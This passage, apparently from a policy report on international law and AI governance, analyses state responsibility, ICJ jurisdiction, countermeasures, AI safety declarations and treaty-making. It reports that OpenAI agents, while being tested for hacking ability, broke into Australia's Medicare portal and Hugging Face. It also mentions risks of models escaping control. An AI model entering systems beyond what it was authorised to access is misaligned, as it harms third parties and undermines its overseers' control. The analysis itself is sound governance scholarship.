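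Reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction. For restitution, the United States might have to get OpenAI to delete the copied files. It could also owe compensation for the cost of the forensic work and repairs. A court may reduce an award where the victim's negligence contributed to the damage, which could matter here because the portal ran on an old system. Satisfaction usually means an apology or an acknowledgment of the breach. In the Corfu case, the ICJ also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping its waters for mines, and held that this finding was itself sufficient satisfaction. Australia might well get only a similar finding for a short intrusion into a statistics server.

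Governments sometimes pay compensation without any finding of fault. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the United States paid Japan $2 million and expressly left aside the question of legal liability. A settlement like this avoids arguments about attribution and causation, but it sets no precedent that later victims can use.

### What Australia did instead

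Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and raised the case in the UN General Assembly. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. On 6 October Kwon repeated the apology in Sydney. He promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future and would review its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The apology and assurances are much like those Australia could have claimed from a state in form, but they do not bind the United States because they came from a company.

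Australia then turned to its own law, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator and will consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that companies will have to report breaches and that a bill is due next year. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on the news aggregator Head Topics, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

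The Australian government has not explained why it made no claim against the United States. The damage was small, which is probably reason enough. Australia also depends on the United States for its defence, and the US government had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Besides, no court was available to hear the claim.

### Finding a court with jurisdiction

Australia accepts the general jurisdiction of the ICJ and relied on it to sue Japan over whaling in the Antarctic, winning in 2014. But both states in such a case must have accepted that jurisdiction, and several of the countries that matter most for AI have not.

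| State | Accepts general jurisdiction? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Ended its acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued |
| China | No | Disowned an earlier Chinese government's declaration in 1972 |
| France | No | Ended its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued over nuclear tests |
| Israel | No | Ended its acceptance in 1985 |
| South Korea, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | No | Have not filed a declaration |
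| United Kingdom | Yes | Requires six months' notice of a claim |
| Canada | Yes | Can add exceptions with immediate effect |
| Germany | Yes | Excludes disputes over its military deployments abroad |
| Japan | Yes | Excludes disputes over living resources of the sea |
| India | Yes | Excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries, among others |

Australia could file a case anyway and invite the United States to consent. France has twice agreed to be sued in this way, but the United States would have little reason to do the same.

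A treaty may give the ICJ jurisdiction before any dispute arises. Libya used such a clause in the Montreal Convention on the safety of aviation to sue the United States in 1992, and the ICJ accepted jurisdiction in 1998. If an AI agent disabled air traffic control, a claimant might try the same treaty, though its offences require intent. For the Medicare case, the closest treaty is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which both Australia and the United States have joined and which requires them to outlaw deliberate unauthorised access to computers. Under Article 45, however, a dispute goes to the ICJ only if both sides agree. The United States has also withdrawn from some of these clauses after losing cases under them. In 2005 it left the protocol on consular relations that Germany and Mexico had used to sue it.

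A victory would still not guarantee payment. The ICJ awarded Britain £843,947 from Albania in the Corfu Channel case in 1949, but the two states did not reach a settlement until 1992. A state that wins in the ICJ may ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but when Nicaragua tried this in October 1986, the United States vetoed the resolution.

### Claims by states that were not injured

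States owe some duties to the international community as a whole, so any state may complain of a breach. The ICJ recognised this in its 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment and gave aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples of what these duties forbid. A state that suffered no injury may demand that the wrongdoer stop and give assurances that it won't repeat the breach. The uninjured state may also claim reparation, but only for the victims.

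The Gambia sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, although The Gambia's own people had not suffered. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let the case proceed because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply.

Nobody has established that a state owes its duty to supervise AI developers to all other states. The break-in at the Medicare portal injured Australia alone, so Kenya or Brazil would have no claim. A state would have better grounds if it objected to a laboratory whose carelessness endangered everyone. It could cite the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion, which held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to all states because the climate is a common concern. The analogy is reasonable for a danger on that scale, but the claimant would still have to persuade the judges that AI poses one.

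The wider right to complain does not remove the need for states to consent to the Court's jurisdiction. In 1991 Portugal sued Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. In its 1995 judgment, the Court agreed that the duty to respect self-determination is owed to all states, but it declined to decide the case because it would have had to rule on whether Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction, had acted lawfully.

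### Countermeasures

If no court is available, an injured state may turn to countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are permitted in response to another state's wrong. For example, Australia might suspend a benefit it owes American companies under a trade treaty, unless the treaty's dispute rules prevented it. Australia would not normally need this justification to end a government contract with OpenAI, because states are generally free to choose their suppliers.

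Under the International Law Commission's articles, Australia would first call on the United States to meet its obligations, then give notice of the planned countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it could act at once if its rights were in urgent danger. The countermeasure must aim to bring about compliance, not simply to punish. It must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far as possible, and it must end when the other state complies. It must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

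Any Australian response over a few internal files would have to be proportionate. Australia would also risk breaking the law itself if it took countermeasures over a breach that had not occurred. In the 1990s Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's withdrawal from a joint dam project by diverting most of the Danube on their shared border. The ICJ ruled in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore unlawful. The risk of misjudging the facts is greater with AI agents than it was in the Danube dispute, because a foreign company holds the evidence.

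A small country that cuts off trade with a large one usually hurts itself more than it hurts the large one, and may face retaliation or lose access to the AI services it needs. Antigua and Barbuda won a World Trade Organization case against the United States over online gambling. In 2007 it obtained permission to suspend up to $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, but it had still not done so more than 15 years later.

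Joint action would help, but states disagree about whether the law allows it. In 2019, Estonia's president argued that states not directly injured by a cyber operation should be able to take countermeasures in support of the victim, while France took the opposite view. The International Law Commission had left the question open in 2001. Even if Estonia's view prevails, a coalition would need members willing to challenge the United States or China over an AI accident, and most members would buy their AI models from one of those two countries.

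### What an advisory opinion on AI could settle

The General Assembly could seek an advisory opinion on AI from the International Court of Justice without American or Chinese consent, and a simple majority has been enough before. In December 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43 to ask the Court about the legality of nuclear weapons. UN agencies can also ask for opinions, but only on questions within their own field. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because the agency's work concerned their health effects, not their legality. The International Telecommunication Union could face the same objection if it asked about loss of control over AI.

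The Assembly would need to phrase its question in general terms. If it asked whether the United States had wronged Australia, the judges might decline to answer, because they would be deciding a dispute between two states without the consent of one of them. Its questions on climate change are a better model. The Assembly asked what obligations states have, and what legal consequences follow when a state causes significant harm by failing to meet them.

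In an advisory opinion on AI, the judges could usefully decide whether the no-harm rule covers damage that stays inside computers. They could also decide whether a host government must have a way of learning about serious incidents at its companies and, if so, to whom it owes that duty. Governments now disagree on these legal questions. The opinion would not be binding, but it would make it harder for the United States to reply that no such rule exists.

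An advisory opinion could not establish how close any model is to escaping control, set a capability threshold, or force a laboratory to disclose its records. The judges would rely on outside science, which is much less settled on AI than it was on climate change. An opinion also would not give any court jurisdiction over a later claim.

The answer could also do harm. In 1996 the ICJ split seven to seven on nuclear weapons, and by its president's casting vote said it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Nuclear powers and their critics have both cited the opinion since. A question about human extinction from AI could easily produce a similar opinion. If the Court found that the duty of care does not cover purely digital harm, a state in Australia's position would be worse off than under the present uncertainty.

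It would be wiser to ask the International Court of Justice only about states' duties of supervision and warning, where it can build on its earlier decisions about sea mines, pulp mills and the climate. The court's climate opinion took 28 months from request to delivery, so an opinion on AI might not arrive before 2029. Political effects can take longer. Britain at first rejected the court's 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, then signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand the islands to Mauritius, after six years of diplomatic pressure.

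## Political declarations on AI safety and how well they are kept

The General Assembly has not yet asked the International Court of Justice about AI, and an answer could take years. Governments and companies can agree on a political declaration in weeks, and they issued three on AI safety between September and November 2026. Nobody can sue over a broken declaration, but declarations can still influence governments and laboratories, mostly when the promises are specific enough for an outsider to notice a breach.

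### Bletchley, Seoul and the first Paris summit

Most of the promises in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) are too vague to break. The 28 countries and the European Union "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks and to act "as appropriate". They "encourage" developers to be open about how they will handle dangerous capabilities, but no developer signed. The governments kept the few definite promises. They agreed to meet again in 2024 and did so in Seoul that May. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio published a full report on AI safety in January 2025.

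In Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary commitments, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that they promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that they would publish safety frameworks explaining how they measured risk. But Tech Monitor points out that they agreed on no common definition of the thresholds. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting its threshold very high.

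According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons. The law firm Freshfields adds that China was not among them and that the thresholds were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

That summit produced no shared thresholds. Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, describes a 799-word statement with 60 signatories that dealt more with economic opportunity than with safety. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance complained of excessive regulation, whereas the British government said the text gave too little practical clarity. In November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that there were still no shared risk limits. States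 had failed to keep one of the few promises they had made with both a date and a recognisable result.

### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland initiated the joint declaration on frontier AI of 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 states, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Her signature does not commit the EU's 27 member states, only eight of which were on that list. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), published a day later, puts the number at 21 countries and names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. By 20 November the number had reached 32, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity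 to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

The leaders "call for" companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution for AI. None of this is a promise by the signatories. The testing would be "mandatory" only under protocols that companies write, and the text does not require any government to pass a law.

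A signatory therefore has almost no commitments to breach. If it concealed a serious AI accident, it would look hypocritical because it had urged others to share reports, but it would not have broken a promise.

The Call is more useful as a list of governments that might support firmer rules. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the Bridgetown summit in November heeded the Call. Australia, another signatory, has since announced a law on mandatory incident reporting, which fits the second demand well. But the law is more likely a response to the Medicare break-in, which Anthony Albanese disclosed two days after the Call appeared, than a result of his signing the Call.

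### The Paris Call and its signatories

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the French presidency's claim that the resulting text was the first to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That claim is somewhat too broad, because companies had already made commitments at the Seoul summit. The novelty was that heads of government and chief executives signed the same document.

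The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list of signatories on 9 November has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's list from a day later also includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI but omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The lists probably come from different stages of the same day's signing.

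Both open calls have gained signatories since, so any count needs a date. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports a video message in which Macron gave the latest figures for Paris.

| Text | Date in 2026 | States | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | 20 and the Commission | None | President of the Republic of Finland |
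| Call for Control | 22 September | 21 and the Commission | None | Stanciuc |
| Call for Control | 20 November | 32 and the Commission | None | Gill, in Global Issues |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 9 | 9 | Dutch government |
| Paris Call | 10 November | 6 | 10 | Stanciuc |
| Paris Call | 20 November | 17 | 10 | Gill, in Global Issues |
| Paris Call | 23 November | 18 | 11 | Macron, in allAfrica |

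US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google and Meta had joined the Seoul commitments, so by this measure company participation has weakened since 2024.

### What a signatory could be caught breaking

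The signatories of the Paris Call "commit" to some things and merely "recognize" or "acknowledge" others. The difference matters because nobody could prove that a signatory had failed to recognize something. Qualifiers also weaken several of the actual commitments. The table lists the promises roughly in order, from the easiest to check to those that are impossible to check.

| Who | Wording | Qualifier or gap | Could an outsider identify a breach? |
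|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers | No date | Yes, since a channel either exists or does not |
| Developers | "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date, recipient or level of detail | Yes, if a company disclosed nothing at all |
| All signatories | "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings of evaluations | Each signatory judges what is sensitive | Partly, once a standard format exists |
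| All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise | Only in countries that have such standards |
| Developers | "commit to implement" ways to shut models down | Operations "within their control" | Seldom before an accident |
| Developers | Support for independent evaluation | "where appropriate", then "as appropriate" again | Hardly ever |
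| All signatories | "are committed to establishing" a common evaluation framework | No date, and nobody in charge | Only if a signatory openly refused |
| All signatories | "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | No deadline, recipient or list of incidents to report | Only in a plain case, such as a concealed accident that later came out |
| Governments | "recognize the need" for law that clarifies liability | No promise to legislate | No |
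| All signatories | "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and timely information on serious incidents | No promise about how quickly to report | No |
| Developers | "acknowledge" the risk of removing safeguards | No promise to act | No |

The promise about shutdown is better than its place in the table suggests. It expressly covers training and internal use, so it would have applied to the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. But "within their control" excludes copies of a model whose weights the developer has published, and arguably stolen copies too. Mistral AI could therefore sign without promising to shut down models that people had already downloaded. The limit is reasonable, since no company can shut down a model on someone else's computer, but it leaves out one of the hardest cases.

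The wording on incidents is the most disappointing part. The signatories commit to reporting in general, but they only recognise the value of sharing "timely information" about serious incidents. OpenAI waited at least four weeks after recording the Medicare break-in before it told the Australian agency. Had the Paris Call been in force, that delay would not clearly have breached it, because the general commitment sets no deadline and does not specify whom a company must tell. In October, OpenAI assured the Australian inquiry that it would notify victims immediately, which was much more definite than the promise it signed in Paris a month later.

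Readers of the press coverage could easily have missed these differences. In ABC Color's account of the French presidency's statement, governments "committed" to clarify responsibility for large-scale harm, but in the signed text they only recognise the need to do so. The account also lists support for independent evaluation among the developers' commitments but omits that it applies only where appropriate.

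The word "commit" could, in principle, create a legal obligation. In 1994 the ICJ held that Qatar and Bahrain had made a binding agreement when their foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended one. The Court gave more weight to the specific commitments in the minutes than to the document's title. A court would almost certainly treat the Paris Call as political, because its commitments are general and governments share most of them with companies, which cannot make treaties.

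The Paris Call sets no consequences for a breach. It creates no secretariat, no complaints procedure and no process for expelling a signatory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions.

### Does it matter that the Paris Call lacks teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, told Stanciuc's publication that the Paris Call lacks effective means of enforcement. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, it had objected to an earlier voluntary text on similar grounds, arguing that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It would prefer common red lines, or things no AI developer may do, with an international body to verify compliance.

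Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said of the statement, "This is what we need", in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* But he thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had not worked before.

Macron responds that such texts come before regulation. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (Journal du Net, 2026) reports an interview in which he said that France and its partners were creating the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI, and that he would press for European rules and urge other countries to follow. He was speaking mainly about protecting children, the subject of a separate charter that companies were about to sign. His office described that charter as a way to inform national and European lawmaking.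 Macron has also suggested making acceptance of the Paris principles a condition of market access, which would give them force through national law.

Another defence is that a declaration can include people who would refuse to sign anything stronger. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, signed but stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models. She might well have refused if the text had required a licensing system. But the United States and China did not sign even this weak version.

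Some evidence supports the "first step" argument. The companies in Seoul promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The frameworks some companies had published probably made that law easier to write. But the promise became enforceable only when a legislature acted, which also supports Martin-Bariteau. The defenders are right that a weak text can lead to a strong one, but their case would be stronger if the Paris Call specified which signatory would legislate and by when.

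### Bridgetown and the proposed risk framework

Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Gill said beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main request, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

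The Bridgetown text differs from the other two because it is a statement by the hosts, so other governments do not break a promise by ignoring it. Berliner Zeitung describes it as a political appeal without firm funding, and reports that it was still unclear who would formally join. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, but there was no evidence of a pledge from either government.

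At the close, António Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and, Xinhua reports, to develop it within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Gill said of its legal status, "It’s not a treaty, it’s not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres does not want one model for every country. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, so that national systems could work together.

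This aim is modest but useful. If Kenya's and Britain's evaluators used the same categories, each could rely on the other's results, and a company could not easily dismiss an unfavourable test as a misunderstanding. Common categories would also help with incidents, but only if there is someone to report them. Citing a World Bank report, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung found no named donors.

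The timetable looks optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel, but governments would still decide whether to use it. Guterres also wants independent and credible oversight, but overseeing laboratories would require the consent of the states that host them, and neither the United States nor China has offered it.

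### How companies kept earlier promises

Researchers have tried to measure whether companies keep their promises. The best-known study concerns eight commitments that President Joe Biden's administration obtained from AI companies starting in July 2023. These included testing before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, and marking AI-generated content. Seven companies signed at first, and sixteen had signed a year later.

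*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divided each commitment into specific criteria and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

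A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them and keep quiet about its defences so as not to help thieves. But if outsiders cannot distinguish a company that guards its weights from one that does not, the public promise gives neither of them much reason to improve. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

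Compliance with the Seoul commitments was easier to check, because the companies had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, so six had apparently missed the deadline. xAI had published only a draft.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would still have scored only 52 per cent. The companies never promised to meet these demanding criteria, so a low score does not prove a breach. But they did promise in the Seoul text not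 to develop a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, and they generally failed to say at what level of capability they would pause development.

Disputes over alleged breaches have tended to be about definitions. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and it had called the first release experimental. Nobody had the authority to decide whether the commitments applied to an experimental release, so both sides could maintain their positions.

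These studies cover conduct up to 2025, and the events of 2026 suggest a further weakness in this way of scoring. OpenAI had the highest score on the White House commitments. Less than a year after the study appeared, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, roughly the kind of test OpenAI had promised to run. A scorer who asked only whether OpenAI tested its models for dangerous capabilities would have given it full marks, and the promise set no standard for running such tests safely.

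It is also hard to know how much of the good conduct resulted from the promises. Several companies tested their models before any government asked them to, and they had commercial reasons to find faults. None of the three studies compares signatories with similar companies that did not sign, so the scores measure how closely practice matches the promises but not how much the promises changed it.

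### How a declaration can gain force without a treaty

**Reputation.** A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff or political goodwill. This works only if the promise is specific, outsiders can see the breach, and people the company needs care about it. The second condition was met reasonably well in the complaint against Google, since anyone could see that the documentation was late. But there is little sign that Google lost customers over the delay. The public repository that the Paris signatories promised could make gaps visible if it showed which companies had submitted nothing.

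States often comply with non-binding rules when they know they will be asked about their compliance again. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues recommendations against money laundering that create no treaty obligations. Its members review one another's laws and practice, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks treat listed countries as riskier, so governments have a financial reason to get off the list. Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, all signatories of the Call for Control, each left the list after making reforms.

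AI has a much weaker version of the money-laundering system. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has published companies' answers to standard questions about a code of conduct from the G7, a group of rich democracies. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The companies report on themselves, and nobody inspects the practices they describe. To resemble the money-laundering system, AI reporting would need a fixed timetable, reviewers with access to the laboratories, and consequences for a bad result. The UN's Global Dialogue meets every year and could provide the timetable.

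A vague promise to test models becomes checkable once engineers agree on a technical standard for how to test them and what counts as a pass. Legislators and customers can then refer to the standard instead of writing their own. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets bank capital standards that have no legal force until its members put them into national law. Something similar has begun with AI. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a company defend itself by showing that it substantially followed a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency. Guterres's framework could serve the same purpose if it is written precisely enough for a court or regulator to apply, without relying heavily on phrases like "as appropriate".

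States can also cite a declaration as evidence of customary law, but this is the slowest route and the least promising one for the 2026 texts. The signatories chose a form without legal obligations, so a claimant could hardly cite their signatures as proof that they felt legally bound. The International Law Commission confirmed in 2018 that only the practice of states and, in some cases, international organisations can create custom, so the companies' signatures do not count.

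Courts also look for participation by the states that a rule would affect most. In 1996 the ICJ declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons in a long series of General Assembly resolutions, partly because many had passed despite substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. A rule on frontier AI that the United States and China had refused to endorse would meet the same objection. Governments that want a customary rule on incident warnings, for example, would need to describe those warnings as something they owe to other states and then give them regularly.

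A state can also bind itself by making a public promise on its own. In 1974 the ICJ held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though no other state had accepted the promise or given anything in return. The Court required a clear and specific public statement, made by someone with authority to speak for the state and with the intention to be bound. The Paris Call lacks the required clarity and intention. If an American president publicly undertook, as a matter of legal obligation, to warn any country whose systems an American AI agent had entered, that undertaking would probably meet the test.

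## How a binding AI treaty would be made and who would have to join

A president's public promise could bind one state to warn others about its AI agents, but governments would need a treaty to bind many states to the same duty. No treaty in force requires states to control the risks of frontier models. One treaty on AI exists, but it is mainly about human rights, and in late October 2026 it still did not have enough ratifications to take effect.

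### The stages of a treaty

A treaty on AI safety would pass through roughly these stages, though states usually make their reservations when they sign or ratify.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments agree to negotiate, and choose the forum and the subject | In a forum that works by consensus, one member can refuse |
| Negotiation | Delegations bargain over a text | The talks drag on, or compromises remove the duties |
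| Adoption | The conference fixes the final wording | The text fails to win the votes that the rules demand |
| Signature | A government indicates that it intends to join | Important states stay away |
| Ratification | A state consents to be bound, usually after its parliament approves | A parliament refuses, or never gets round to voting |
| Reservations | A state excludes or changes a rule for itself | Exceptions leave little of the treaty intact |
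| Entry into force | The treaty begins to bind the states that ratified it | Too few states ratify, or a required state does not |

The mandate affects how easily governments can avoid a binding treaty. If the mandate is to negotiate one, a reluctant government has to argue against a goal it has already accepted, but if it is only to discuss the subject, delegates can finish their work with a report.

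Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main treaty about treaties, a conference by default adopts a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Many conferences choose consensus instead, meaning that no state formally objects. Consensus makes the important states more likely to join later, but it also lets any of them block the text.

Signing a treaty has a small legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not ratify. In 2000, President Clinton signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Bush administration ended the resulting duty in 2002 by announcing that the United States would not join.

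Ratification is the hardest stage for the United States, because the Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can stop a treaty. A president can sometimes avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, which still binds the country under international law. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, because existing American law already let the government carry it out. A treaty on reporting AI accidents could take the same route only if federal agencies already had the power to demand the reports. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties. It is unlikely to refuse one that the leadership wants, so resistance would appear earlier, during the negotiations.

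Reservations can persuade a hesitant state to join, but they weaken the treaty. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it used a reservation to refuse any duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. A state might similarly accept a duty to test frontier models but exclude models it trains for its armed forces. Negotiators can prevent this by banning reservations in the treaty, although some governments may then refuse to join.

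### Consensus and the autonomous weapons talks

States have spent more than a decade in Geneva working on rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They meet under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially inhumane weapons through separate protocols. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

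António Guterres wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed to launch them at the convention's review conference in November. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had already reported in September that the United States and Russia might prevent a deal. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules and names Israel as another opponent.

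The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate one. The compromise is somewhat better than an agreement to keep talking, because the experts have to produce an instrument of some kind, but any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

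States did reach consensus under the same convention and rule in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had come to depend on them. Military powers are already investing heavily in autonomous weapons, so they would give up more by accepting a ban. Frontier models are similar, because governments see them as a source of economic and military strength. A treaty on civilian safety would require states to give up less, since a state that contained its dangerous tests could keep its models. The autonomous weapons talks therefore show the risk of choosing a consensus forum, but they are weaker evidence that states would reject every rule on AI.

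States frustrated by a forum's consensus rule can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines gave up on the Geneva convention and held separate negotiations led by Canada. The treaty they adopted in September 1997 entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The landmine treaty could still achieve much without them because many other states had mines to destroy. An AI treaty without the United States and China, however, would leave out most of the developers it was meant to control.

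### The test ban treaty, which waits for named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how a treaty can fail at a later stage. In August 1996 India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. But India could still prevent the treaty from entering into force.

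The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty binds nobody until it is ratified by all 44 states that its drafters listed as having nuclear reactors or research programmes. The drafters wanted to avoid a ban that left out some of the countries most able to test. Thirty years later, nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

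The treaty has still had some effect. States built a worldwide network to detect explosions, and since 1998 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. But no state can invoke the treaty's inspection procedure until every required state has ratified it.

Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice about which countries must ratify it before it takes effect. If they named every country with a frontier developer, either the United States or China alone could block the treaty indefinitely. If they named none, it might take effect quickly among states that train no frontier models.

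### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe produced the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the negotiations took two years and involved the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States. The Council's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and governments began to sign it that September.

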